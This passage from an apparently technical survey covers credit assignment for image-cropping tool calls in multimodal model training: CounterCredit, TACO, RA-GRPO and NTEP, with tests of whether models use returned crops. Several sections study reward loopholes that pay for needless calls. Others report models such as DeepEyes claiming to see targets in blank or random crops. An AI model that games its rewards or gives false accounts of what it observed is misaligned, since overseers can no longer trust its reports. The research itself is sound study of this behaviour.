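Peng and colleagues' method, CounterCredit, goes back to the point just before each call in a correct rollout and compares three ways of continuing:

1. The model answers at once, without the call.
2. The model makes the call, receives the real crop and then answers at once.
3. The model makes the same call but receives a random piece of the image, of the same size, and then answers at once. The program tries three random pieces and averages the results.

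For a multiple-choice question, the score $U$ of a continuation is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, divided by the total probability of all the options. Two differences then describe the call:

$$D = U_{\mathrm{real}} - U_{\mathrm{now}}, \qquad E = U_{\mathrm{real}} - \bar U_{\mathrm{rand}}$$

$D$ measures whether the model needed to look, and $E$ measures whether it used the pixels it received. The table shows four calls from V\*.

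| Call | Answer now | Real crop | Random crops | $D$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and used | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 | +0.56 | +0.48 |
| Needed, not used | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.95 | +0.23 | −0.07 |
| Used, not needed | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.78 | −0.39 |

The top row is from a question about which side of a dog a shopping cart is on. The model favored the wrong side until it received a crop showing both the dog and the cart. In the next row, the real crop also raised the score, but random crops raised it further, so receiving any picture seems to have made the model more willing to commit to the right answer. The bottom row is from a question about a man in green shorts near a boat. The crop left out the man, and the model's reasoning then led it to abandon a correct answer.

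CounterCredit verifies a call if the final answer is correct and both $D$ and $E$ are above 0.05. Verified calls earn a rebate and all others pay a charge:

$$P = \min\Big(0.7,\ 0.5\sum_{\text{verified}}\big(\min(D_i, E_i) - 0.05\big)\Big) - 0.05\,n_{\text{unverified}}$$

The call about the dog earns 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.05) = 0.215. The correct answer adds 1, so the rollout's reward is 1.215. A useless second call would lower it to 1.165. Since a rollout can make at most six calls, the charges never exceed 0.30, and every correct rollout gets a higher reward than every wrong one. Random crops would lower the reward on average. When the team replaced the real crop with a random one, it passed both tests about 2.5% of the time, too rarely for the rebates to offset the charges.

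As an unwanted side effect, the rule lets a model earn more by being unsure before it looks than by working out the answer directly, which earns 1.

The advantage of rollout $j$ combines its outcome $O_j$ and its price $P_j$:

$$\hat A_j = \frac{O_j - \bar O}{\max(\mathrm{std}(O),\ 0.15)} + (P_j - \bar P)$$

The penalty is not divided by a standard deviation, so one more useless call lowers the advantage by 0.05 relative to an otherwise identical rollout, unless every rollout on the question fails, in which case the penalty has no effect. The program measures each call separately, but the advantage applies to the whole rollout. A useful crop and a useless one in the same rollout therefore get equal reinforcement, and the model can learn the difference only from comparisons with other rollouts.

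The penalty for calls also applies to useful calls in failed rollouts. When the team removed it from failed rollouts, calls on V\* rose from 1.78 to 2.27 per question and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.4%. A wrong answer then incurred no penalty for its calls, while a correct answer with one unverified call still did.

### Better calls more than fewer calls

Peng and colleagues trained the same SFT model with different rewards on the same 16,000 questions. In the table, a "spurious" call fails at least one of the two tests. Accuracy is in per cent, and the average covers seven benchmarks.

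| Training | V\* | Average | Calls on V\* | Spurious calls on V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.7 | 65.0 | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Outcome reward | 80.1 | 68.9 | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| CounterCredit, test $E$ only | 82.2 | 69.4 | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| CounterCredit, test $D$ only | 84.3 | 71.3 | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| CounterCredit, no rebate | 81.2 | 70.0 | 1.35 | 62.2% |
| CounterCredit, no charge | 85.9 | 73.1 | 2.70 | 48.7% |
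| CounterCredit, outcome and price in one reward | 62.8 | 64.5 | 0.78 | 62.5% |
| CounterCredit | 89.5 | 76.1 | 1.78 | 31.4% |

The full CounterCredit method made almost as many calls as the model trained with an outcome reward, so its gains seem to come mostly from better calls. The spurious-call rate is weak evidence for this because it uses the same two scores as the reward. A more independent check stopped each rollout at its first call and compared answers given with and without the crop. On V\*, adding the crop changed accuracy from 77.5% to 76.4% for the model trained with the outcome reward, and from 78.5% to 85.3% for the one trained with CounterCredit.

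In the version with a single combined reward, the penalty for calls seems to have been too strong, since calls fell by more than half and V\* accuracy fell below that of the SFT model. The combined reward may not be the only cause, because this version also lacked the lower limit of 0.15. Yan and colleagues worried that a penalty would be too weak in a combined reward, but their experiments did not include this comparison.

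The outcome-reward model is a weak baseline. Mini-o3 was also trained with an outcome reward, after SFT on nearly the same examples, and scored 87.4% on V\* in the team's tests. CounterCredit beat Mini-o3 by only four questions on V\*, but by 3.4 points on the seven-benchmark average. It also made fewer calls per V\* question, 1.78 compared with 2.50 for Mini-o3.

### Before and after the tool

Instead of probabilities, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, compare answers. Their model writes code to crop, rotate or calculate. The training program has it answer once just before the code runs and once after it has received the result and reasoned about it. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a missing answer 0. The value of the tool use is

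$$\Delta = r(a_{\mathrm{after}}) - r(a_{\mathrm{before}})$$

which is +2 if a wrong answer becomes right, −2 if a right answer becomes wrong and 0 if nothing changes.

The subtraction removes credit for what the model could already answer before the call. It also keeps the model from earning extra reward by writing its answer early, which would raise both scores. When the team rewarded the sum of the two scores instead, accuracy on V\* fell from 89.6% to 85.1%.

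But $\Delta$ includes the effects of the code, any further calls and all the reasoning that follows, as well as the returned image. If the early answer is wrong only because the model hasn't finished reasoning, later reasoning can correct it after a useless crop, and the call still gets full credit. In Peng and colleagues' audit on V\*, 42% of the calls that a TACO-style test credited were both needed and used, and another 19% helped but random crops would have worked as well. With an outcome reward, 13% of the credited calls were both needed and used.

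CounterCredit leaves out the later reasoning by asking for an answer right after the crop. But both methods also force an answer just before the call. If the model has just written that it needs to zoom in, that answer may be worse than one it would have reached by continuing to reason without a tool. This makes calls look more necessary than they are. It also gives the model a reason to delay its reasoning until after the call, because a wrong early answer increases the measured benefit.

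Unlike CounterCredit, TACO gives different parts of a rollout different advantages. It uses $\Delta$ to decide which tokens receive the ordinary advantage for the final answer:

| Answer before → after | Tokens that receive the answer's advantage |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | All |
| Right → wrong | The call and the reasoning after it |
| Right → right | The reasoning before the call |
| Wrong → wrong | The reasoning before the call |

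The good crop of the shop sign is not penalized when the model swaps two digits, and a crop of the wrong shop is not penalized either, because in both cases the answer is wrong before and after the call.

A further advantage, with a weight of 0.15, comes from normalising $\Delta$ across the rollouts on a question. It applies to the whole rollout unless the call spoiled a right answer. This can reward needless calls. Suppose all eight rollouts on an easy question make a call. Seven are right before and after it, and the call changes the eighth from right to wrong. $\Delta$ is then 0 for the seven and −2 for the eighth, so each of the seven needless calls gets an advantage of +0.38, or +0.06 after weighting. If all eight are right before and after, every advantage is zero and nothing discourages the calls.

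Feng and colleagues report an average of 72.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 70.0% when every token received the answer's advantage. They infer that the model became selective about calling tools because it was fast and its responses shortened by about a tenth during training, but shorter reasoning could also explain either result. When Peng and colleagues trained their own model with a TACO-style reward, it made 2.45 calls per V\* question, more than with an outcome reward, and scored 85.1%. They tested only the reward, not TACO's rule for distributing credit.

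*ASTERISM* (2026) assigns credit more finely, to individual tokens. For questions with several images, it keeps the response fixed and compares each token's likelihood given all the images with its likelihood given the best single image.

### Five kinds of question

In *R²*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) test both whole questions and individual calls. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on each question five times with a crop tool and five times without, then sorted the questions by the number of correct answers. The table gives the sorting rules and the percentage of questions in each category for four of their seven benchmarks.

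| Category | Right with tool | Right without | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | VisualProbe | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Independent | 4–5 | 4–5 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 19.6 | 27.1 |
| Tool-Beneficial | 4–5 | 0–2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Challenging | 0–1 | 0–1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 54.6 | 35.8 |
| Tool-Harmful | 0–2 | 4–5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Ambiguous | All other cases | | 19.4 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 21.8 |

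For a question to count as Tool-Beneficial or Tool-Harmful, the model must also have called the tool in at least three of the five runs where it could. Of the seven benchmarks, ZoomBench had the highest share of Tool-Beneficial questions, at 12.44%.

That figure understates how often the tool helps, because the rule is strict. A question that goes from no correct answers without the tool to three out of five with it counts as Ambiguous. On V\*, no question qualified as Tool-Beneficial, yet the same model scored 74.9% without the tool and 84.3% with it, a difference of 18 questions. The shares also depend on the model. When the runs with the tool came from Mini-o3, 12.0% of V\* questions and 15.4% of ZoomBench questions were Tool-Beneficial.

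### Does the reasoning depend on the crop?

The test of a single call, Visual Feedback Dependency (VFD), uses the text $u$ that the model wrote between receiving a crop and its next call or answer. If $h$ is everything before the crop, $v$ the real crop and $\tilde v_j$ one of three random crops of the same size, then

$$d = \ell(u \mid h, v) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\ell(u \mid h, \tilde v_j)$$

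where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A low $d$ means that the model would have been about as likely to write the same text after seeing another part of the image.

Helm and Gurevych used the same idea to train a model to aim its calls. Unlike CounterCredit's $E$, neither measure uses the correct answer, so a careful description of an irrelevant part of the image, such as a wall, can score highly.

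Zhao, Wang and Yang compared VFD with Gemini 3 Flash's judgements of whether each call was necessary. VFD scored a necessary call above a redundant one 77% of the time on VisualProbe and 64% on ZoomBench, compared with 50% by chance. On 93 ZoomBench calls that people also judged, the figure was 81% using the human labels. VFD therefore helps distinguish necessary calls from redundant ones, but it often scores a redundant call above a necessary one.

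Their training method, Redundancy-Aware GRPO (RA-GRPO), turns both tests into a cost. During the first 10% of training, it sets a threshold for each data source so that 30% of calls fall below it. After that, it scores one randomly chosen call in each rollout. If the score is below the threshold, all $M$ calls that it could have scored count as redundant, and otherwise none do. The cost of rollout $i$ is

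$$C_i = M_i z_i + 0.5\,N_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{Tool-Independent}]$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the score was below the threshold and $N_i$ is the number of calls. The cost affects only correct rollouts:

$$A_i = A_i^{\mathrm{out}} + 0.2\,\frac{\bar C^{+} - C_i}{4}$$

Here $A_i^{\mathrm{out}}$ is the usual advantage, $\bar C^{+}$ is the average cost of the correct rollouts, and 4 is the maximum number of calls. Suppose four rollouts on a Tool-Independent question are all correct. Two answer directly, and the other two each make one call with a high VFD score. The direct answers get +0.0125 and the others get −0.0125, a twelfth of the adjustment HDPO makes in the same case. In the other categories, a call with a high VFD score adds nothing to a rollout's cost.

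### One call for almost every question

Across seven benchmarks, RA-GRPO made 12.39% fewer calls than plain GRPO (0.99 per question instead of 1.13). Their accuracy was about equal, at 68.13% and 67.98% respectively. When accuracy was averaged over the five categories instead, RA-GRPO scored 3.35 points higher, at 62.99% compared with 59.64%.

Most of the 3.35 points come from very few answers. Tool-Harmful questions make up one fifth of the category average but only 166 of the 6,569 answers (HR-Bench repeats each question four times with the options in a different order). RA-GRPO got 23 more of those 166 right than plain GRPO did, which adds 2.8 points.

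The model also didn't learn when to call. RA-GRPO removed repeated calls, but the model still averaged 0.97 calls per question on Tool-Independent questions and 1.00 on Tool-Beneficial ones. A cruder version that counted every call as redundant was much more selective, averaging 0.27 calls on Tool-Independent questions and 0.74 on Tool-Beneficial ones. It was just as accurate on the Tool-Independent questions but scored 6.5 points lower on the Tool-Beneficial ones, and its benchmark average was 1.6 points lower.

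Even the 12.39% reduction is uncertain. When the team removed either the VFD penalty or the extra penalty for Tool-Independent questions, the model made more calls than with plain GRPO, which has no penalty. Since a small penalty shouldn't increase calls, differences between training runs may be as large as the reduction.

Another SFT model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made only 0.52 calls per question before RA-GRPO training and stopped using the tool entirely after it. The trained model still scored 62.6%, compared with 60.0% for a released version trained by reinforcement learning that kept using the tool.

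### Rewarding the path of evidence

The methods so far judge a call by its effect on the model's answers or text. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies in advance what evidence a question requires. Its Necessary Tool-Evidence Path (NTEP) lists the steps, each with a goal, a tool and the information the model should obtain. For the telephone number, the single step would be to find the sign, crop it and read the digits.

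Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the paths from the model's own earlier attempts. It removes unnecessary steps from successful attempts and fills in missing ones where the model failed. During reinforcement learning, another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, judges whether each call pursues a goal on the path and whether the reasoning afterwards contains the required information. For a path of $N$ steps, the reward is

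$$R_{\mathrm{NTEP}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(0.7\,H_{\mathrm{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\mathrm{goal}} - 0.3\,M_{\mathrm{goal}} - 0.1\,D_{\mathrm{dup}}\right)$$

where $H_{\mathrm{info}}$ counts the pieces of information obtained, $H_{\mathrm{goal}}$ the goals pursued, $M_{\mathrm{goal}}$ the calls that match no goal and $D_{\mathrm{dup}}$ the repeated calls for the same goal. Training adds half of this value to the rewards for the answer and the format.

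A rollout that crops the sign and reads the number correctly earns 0.5 from this part of the reward. If it crops a blank wall first, it earns 0.35. If it crops only the sign but misreads the digits, it earns 0.15, so a good call can earn some reward even in a failed rollout.

When the model was rewarded only for pursuing goals, without the penalty for repetition, it averaged 5.36 calls per question and scored 34.6% on the search benchmarks. With the full reward, it averaged 1.55 calls and scored 59.4%. In one case, the model without the penalty looked up when a video game came out on the Nintendo Switch, found the date with its first search and then ran eight more searches for it. A model trained only on answers averaged 3.11 calls and was as accurate overall as the full-reward model, but it was trained on different questions.

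The reward gives the model little practice in answering without tools. Only 5 of the 4,855 questions used to train the final model, NTEP-8B, have a path with no tool calls.

### Crops and web searches in the same model

NTEP-8B starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and can crop, search the web with text and search for similar images. Long and colleagues tested the finished model on the same questions with and without these tools. Offering them raised accuracy from 51.8% to 68.8%, but nearly all of the improvement came from web search:

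| Benchmarks | Questions | Gains | Harms | Net change | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that require outside facts | 1,126 | 391 | 27 | +32.3 points | Text and image search |
| V\*, HR-Bench 4K and 8K | 1,191 | 117 | 88 | +2.4 points | Crop |

On the visual benchmarks, the model averaged about one crop per question, although it could answer 79% without any tool. For every four wrong answers that the tools corrected, they made three right answers wrong. Web search supplies facts that aren't in the picture, so the model rarely has a good direct answer for it to replace.

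In a separate test, the team gave a checkpoint of NTEP-8B, which had never used the crop tool in training, only the search tools and then added the crop tool. Average accuracy on the visual benchmarks rose from 75.0% to 82.3%, while calls fell from 1.68 to 1.29 per question. The team concludes that the habit of seeking evidence carried over to a new tool. But the original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.4% on these benchmarks without tools, so much of the rise may come from replacing pointless web searches with crops.

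### Compute and range of tools

All four methods add work only during training:

| Method | Extra work | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| CounterCredit | Five scoring passes for each call in a correct rollout | Crop only |
| TACO | Two short answers for each rollout with a call | Any code with a checkable effect on the answer |
| RA-GRPO | Ten runs per question beforehand, then four scoring passes per rollout with a call | Crop in training |
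| NTEP | A path for each question from a larger model, and a judge model for every call | Crop, image search and text search |

A scoring pass computes probabilities for existing text, which takes much less compute than generating a new rollout. Training with CounterCredit took 28% longer than with an outcome reward alone, or about 34 extra hours on eight H100 processors, and these passes accounted for most of the extra time. TACO probably takes the least compute of the four because its two answers are short and need no judge.

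CounterCredit is limited to crops because it needs a harmless substitute for what the tool returns. A random piece of the image can replace a crop, but there is no obvious substitute for a web page or a calculation. Zhao, Wang and Yang also applied VFD to tools that highlight part of an image or draw boxes on it, using the unedited image as the substitute, though they didn't train a model with those tools. TACO avoids the problem by comparing only answers. But it treats a rollout's calls as a single unit, and almost all the rollouts in its experiments have only one call.

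NTEP can evaluate several different tools in one rollout, but the credit it assigns is only as reliable as the path and the judge. In a check of 100 cases, the judge agreed with people 97% of the time. The paths are harder to verify, and Gemini had to reconstruct 38% of the paths in the original training set from failed attempts.

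## Do models use what the tool returns?

CounterCredit replaces a crop with a random piece of the image to calculate how much to reward a tool call. Researchers can test a trained model the same way, by letting it call the tool as usual, replacing the crops it gets back, and checking whether its answers change. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the contents of its crops. The contents may have mattered if accuracy falls, but the replacement may also have confused the model.

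In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner crops of the wrong place, and accuracy on V\* barely changed. Accuracy fell far more when GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the models' written reasoning. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) quote a loss of 0.5 percentage points for a version of the test that replaced the crops with noise, compared with 13 points for corrupted text.

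That comparison may understate how much the crops matter. An inserted mistake can give the model a wrong answer directly, while a model given a wrong crop still has the whole image. Liu and colleagues also kept the original reasoning when they changed the crops, so in rollouts with several calls, that text could still describe what the real crops had shown.

### Questions that need a closer look

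*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark on which a view of the whole image is rarely enough to answer the question. Its 300 questions are about crowded street views, shelves, documents and maps, and in 99% of them the target covers at most 1% of the image. One question asks for the title of the sixth book on a particular shelf. Models could crop the image up to 100 times per question.

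The table shows accuracy in per cent. With black crops, the model still sees the whole image and chooses its own boxes, but the tool returns a black image of the right size instead of each crop.

| Model | Question only | Tool-free | Black crops | Real crops | V\*, black crops | V\*, real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.67 | 16.33 | 12.00 | 56.00 | 84.29 | 97.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.67 | 15.11 | 13.33 | 48.00 | 87.43 | 96.86 |
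| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 8.00 | 13.11 | 13.33 | 36.78 | 86.91 | 93.72 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 8.33 | 17.89 | 15.33 | 31.78 | 86.39 | 91.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.33 | 14.33 | 8.33 | 31.22 | 75.92 | 97.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 10.56 | 7.00 | 28.44 | 76.44 | 95.81 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4.00 | 15.00 | 6.67 | 22.11 | 80.63 | 93.72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.67 | 10.78 | 10.00 | 19.33 | 82.72 | 93.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.67 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 11.44 | 85.34 | 92.67 |

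On VisualNeedle, returning black crops removed the tool's benefit for almost every model. The gaps are much larger than the grading error. People checked 1,800 answers and found the automatic scores about 3 points too high.

On V\*, the same models still scored between 75.92% and 87.43% with black crops. They scored only 32 to 46% from the question alone, so the whole photograph must have supplied most of what they needed. A V\* score of 85% is therefore not evidence that a model used its crops. Some V\* questions seem to depend on the crops, since accuracy was 5 to 21 points higher with real crops than with black ones. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the models on V\* without the tool, so part of that difference may be harm from the black crops rather than benefit from the real ones.

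Eight of the nine models did worse on VisualNeedle with black crops than with no tool. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 15.4 points higher with real crops than with black ones, but only 7.1 points higher than without a tool. On HR-Bench, it got 47.5% right from the question alone and 38.5% when it had the image but received black crops. The gain over the tool-free condition is therefore a better measure of how much the tool helps than the gain over black crops.

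### What each replacement rules out

A black picture removes the evidence, but it is also a strange thing for a tool to return. Chen and colleagues therefore tried four other replacements on two of the models:

| What comes back | Explanation of the tool's benefit that it tests | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crop | | 31.22 | 56.00 |
| No tool | | 14.33 | 16.33 |
| Black picture | Making calls and taking more steps is enough | 8.33 | 12.00 |
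| Blurred crop | A rough view of the chosen region is enough | 11.33 | 14.00 |
| Crop reduced to coarse blocks | The same | 12.67 | 17.33 |
| Random crop | Any sharp piece of the image is enough | 23.67 | 25.67 |
| Random crop without the target | Sharp pieces help even if they miss the target | 10.33 | 13.33 |

Blurred crops lowered accuracy nearly as much as black ones, so the drop wasn't just a reaction to black images. Both models needed fine detail. Random crops still gave GPT-5.4 more than half of its usual gain. It makes about 11 calls per question, so it has many chances to receive the target by accident. The benefit disappeared when the random crops excluded the target.

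Models can receive the target and still answer wrongly. In 77% of GPT-5.4's runs, at least one crop contained the whole target, but only 31% of its answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the target about as often (78%) and got 56% right. When GPT-5.4 received the target, it did so after 2.2 crops on average and then made 9.75 more. The target may not have been legible in the crops that contained it, because even a crop covering a quarter of the picture counts.

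Training for visual search didn't ensure a benefit either. DeepEyes scored 9.0% on VisualNeedle without its tool and 7.7% with it.

### Three routes from a call to an answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, use a causal diagram to separate the ways in which a tool can affect an answer. If $I$ is the image, $Q$ the question, $T_i$ a call, $O_i$ the crop it returns and $Y$ the answer, then

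$$T_i = f(I, Q, T_{<i}, O_{<i}), \qquad O_i = E(I, T_i), \qquad Y = f(I, Q, T_{1:n}, O_{1:n})$$

where $f$ is the model and $E$ is the software that cuts out the crop. The direct route runs from the image and question to the answer. A second route runs from the call through the crop to the answer, and this is the one that developers want. There is also a shortcut from the call to the answer that bypasses the crop. A model that asks to zoom in "to confirm" that a glove is rubber may become surer of rubber whatever comes back.

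The team intervened at three levels. At the policy level, they compared each model with and without its tool. At the trajectory level, they replaced every crop as the model worked, so its later reasoning and calls could respond to the replacements. This avoids the leak in Liu and colleagues' experiment. At the step level, they replaced a single crop and left everything before it unchanged.

They tested six models on V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench, a smaller version of MME-RealWorld, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe. These make five benchmarks in the main text, which combines the three VisualProbe parts, and seven in the appendix.

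The table combines the policy and trajectory tests on V\*. Accuracy is in per cent, and call counts are averages per question with real crops.

| Model | Calls | Tool-free | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Black crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | | 82.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.9 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 0.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | | 81.7 |
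| Mini-o3 | 2.1 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.1 | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.1 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 53.9 |

DeepEyes called its tool on most questions, but changing what the tool returned shifted its accuracy by less than 2 points on every benchmark. Thyme's score was also steady, but that is much weaker evidence that it ignores the tool's output, because it made only one call for every ten questions. Pixel Reasoner seems to ignore its crops on V\* but not on the smaller version of MME-RealWorld, where random crops lowered its accuracy from 64.4% to 49.3%, below the 54.4% it scored without a tool.

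Accuracy collapsed for the other three models, and missing evidence was only part of the reason. The models often identified the crop as wrong and called the tool again. Mini-o3 went from 2 calls per question to 9, and it reached the limit of 12 on 85% of questions. Many of these rollouts ended without an answer. When forced to answer at the limit, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered to 73.0%, still 11 points below its accuracy without tools. The whole image was available in both conditions, so the random crops must have done harm as well as withholding useful detail.

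Black crops hurt the two Qwen models less than random crops did. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B treated the black crop as a technical fault, went back to the original image and correctly identified the glove as rubber. A random crop looks like a valid result, so it is harder to recognize as an error. When DeepEyes was given an image of pure noise for the same question, it wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of something like rubber.

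### What models write about a crop they didn't choose

Zhao and colleagues tested such descriptions directly by returning random crops without the target, as well as plain grey and black pictures. DeepEyes claimed to see the target in nearly all the random crops and 98% of the plain pictures. Pixel Reasoner claimed to see it in 57% of the random crops and 95% of the plain pictures. CodeV rarely claimed to see a missing target, but it denied seeing the target in 88% of the crops that did show it.

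These figures describe the model's first response to a crop, not the effect on its final answer. CodeV, for example, sometimes responded that it did not see the target, then zoomed again and answered correctly.

When the team repeated the DeepEyes training, the share of target-free crops about which the model made false claims rose from 52% to 100%. For their own model, FaithTwI, the share was only 2%. They credit the selection of its training questions, but the earlier SFT stage seems to matter far more. The rate was 7% without question selection or the reward for direct answers, and 96% without SFT. The 1,000 SFT examples include some in which the first crop misses the target and the model says so before looking elsewhere.

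### One crop at a time

For the step-level test, Wang and colleagues score the model's answer before each call, after the real crop and after three random ones, much as CounterCredit does. Their score is a gap $g$, the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. The contribution of a crop, which they call Visual Evidence Gain, is its gap minus the average for the random crops:

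$$\mathrm{VEG}_i = g_i^{\mathrm{real}} - g_i^{\mathrm{random}}$$

Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.90 and the strongest wrong option 0.05 after the real crop, compared with 0.65 and 0.25 after a random crop. The gaps are 0.85 and 0.40, so the real crop's measured contribution is 0.45. Subtracting removes the shortcut, because the call is the same in both cases. But the difference can also be positive because the random crop misled the model, even if the real crop gave it no useful information.

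On V\*, a call with a real crop widened DeepEyes's gap by 0.41 on average, but a random crop widened it by 0.36, so nearly all of the apparent benefit would have come from any part of the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.20 and almost zero, so its gains depended on the content of the crop. But 64% of its calls came when the gap was already above 0.95, and these added almost nothing. The rest added 0.55 on average. Mini-o3's first call added 0.10, while its fourth and later calls added about 0.01.

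### Two kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to define two failures. In "Calling Without Looking", the gap exceeds 0.95 before the first call, or every crop in the rollout contributes less than 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", at least one crop contributes 0.01 or more, but the model keeps calling after the gap has passed 0.95 or reaches the limit. Rollouts that include calls and show neither failure count as calibrated. The table shows the percentage of V\* rollouts in each group, and how many points of the gain over tool-free answers came from calibrated rollouts.

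| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Gain from calibrated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.5 of 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 3.5 of 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 7.6 of 6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 3.3 of 5.5 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated rollouts are a fifth of the total but account for more than the whole gain, because the other groups lost accuracy overall. Calibrated rollouts account for about 80% of the gain for Qwen3-VL-4B and about 60% for Mini-o3. At a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, however, calibrated rollouts contribute only 2.0 of Mini-o3's 5.5-point gain.

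The gains are concentrated in this group, which isn't surprising. The gap measures confidence in the correct answer, so a rollout can be calibrated only if the model wasn't already sure of that answer and a crop made it more likely. Those are the cases in which a tool can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The small number of calibrated rollouts is more informative than the concentration of gains among them.

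"Calling Without Looking" also misdescribes many of the rollouts it covers. If the model is already sure of the right answer, a crop can't contribute much, even if the model examines it closely. Such calls are unnecessary, but the model may still have looked at the crop. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures are of this kind. The name fits DeepEyes better, since even its calls at lower confidence contributed little.

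Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards cause both failures. They haven't tested this by training models with different rewards, and outcome rewards can't be the full explanation for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, which also received bonuses for calling tools.

### Training a model that never receives the crop

All these tests give a model trained with returned images something different from what it received in training. Shao and colleagues avoid this mismatch with TextCall. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write tool calls, but in both training and testing they replace every returned image with a short message saying that the output was skipped. The model still receives the original image throughout.

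The table compares this with normal SFT on the same examples. The mean covers V\*, both versions of HR-Bench, the general test MMStar and two tests of spatial reasoning.

| SFT examples | What comes back | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No tool, direct answer | 80.6 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 73.9 |
| None | Image | 62.8 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| 9,500 | Image | 71.7 | 63.0 | 54.0 | 64.4 |
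| 9,500 | Message | 77.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| 65,000 | Image | 78.5 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| 65,000 | Message | 78.0 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 71.2 |

On average, TextCall matched or beat normal training with both 9,500 and 65,000 examples. The team concludes that most of the benefit of a call comes from its text, which specifies where to look and what to find. But the untrained model did better on average than all four trained models when it answered directly, so there is no gain over direct answering to attribute to either the text or the image. SFT mostly recovered accuracy that the model had lost when it was offered a tool.

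Further tests of the text are inconclusive. On three benchmarks, the version with 9,500 examples averaged 73.1%. Removing the reasoning from the calls lowered this to 61.8%, and removing the code lowered it to 66.3%, which suggests that both matter. However, removing both gave 71.6%. The team attributes this to a model trained on empty calls falling back on answering directly, which again shows how well models can score on these benchmarks with direct answers. In another experiment, the team shuffled the crop coordinates among the training examples, and average accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, so if the text of a call helps, the reason isn't that it gives the correct location.

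Shao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 of the training questions. It answered 73.5% correctly with the original image and 73.1% with only the reasoning and code from the first tool call. However, that text can include details that the model that wrote it had seen in the image, and the test didn't include the returned crops.

The two versions trained on 65,000 examples then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correctness and format but not tool calls. The normal version stopped calling the tool by step 300 and still made no calls at step 800. TextCall's calls also collapsed around step 200 but recovered, and at step 800 it called on 75% of questions. Those calls returned nothing, though the team sees the continued calling as an advantage. The normal version, now answering directly, scored about 75% on V\* and 77% on HR-Bench 4K, compared with 82% and 74%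 for TextCall, so neither was clearly better.

TextCall took 29% less time per V\* question than the normally trained version, mainly because it had no returned images to process. On benchmarks like these, a direct answer would avoid the call as well.

### Why the two results differ

TextCall scored almost the same without the returned image, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 44 points on VisualNeedle. Some of that loss may be confusion, since Gemini wasn't trained with missing images. But confusion doesn't explain why Gemini scored 40 points higher with real crops than without the tool. The sixth book's title is rarely legible in the whole image, and no message or coordinates can supply it.

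TextCall's benchmarks rarely create that situation, because the model can answer most of their questions from the image it already has. The normally trained version had also never learned to benefit from its crops, so removing them could do little harm. The experiment is good evidence that training on tool calls doesn't necessarily teach a model to use the results, but weak evidence that the results are useless.

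Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to one base model, one set of training examples, one run and one group of benchmarks. They suggest that returned images may still matter where words can't capture the evidence, such as slight differences between curves in architectural drawings. VisualNeedle points to a more ordinary case, in which words could describe the evidence but the model has to see it first.

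## How much of the gain in accuracy comes from the tool?

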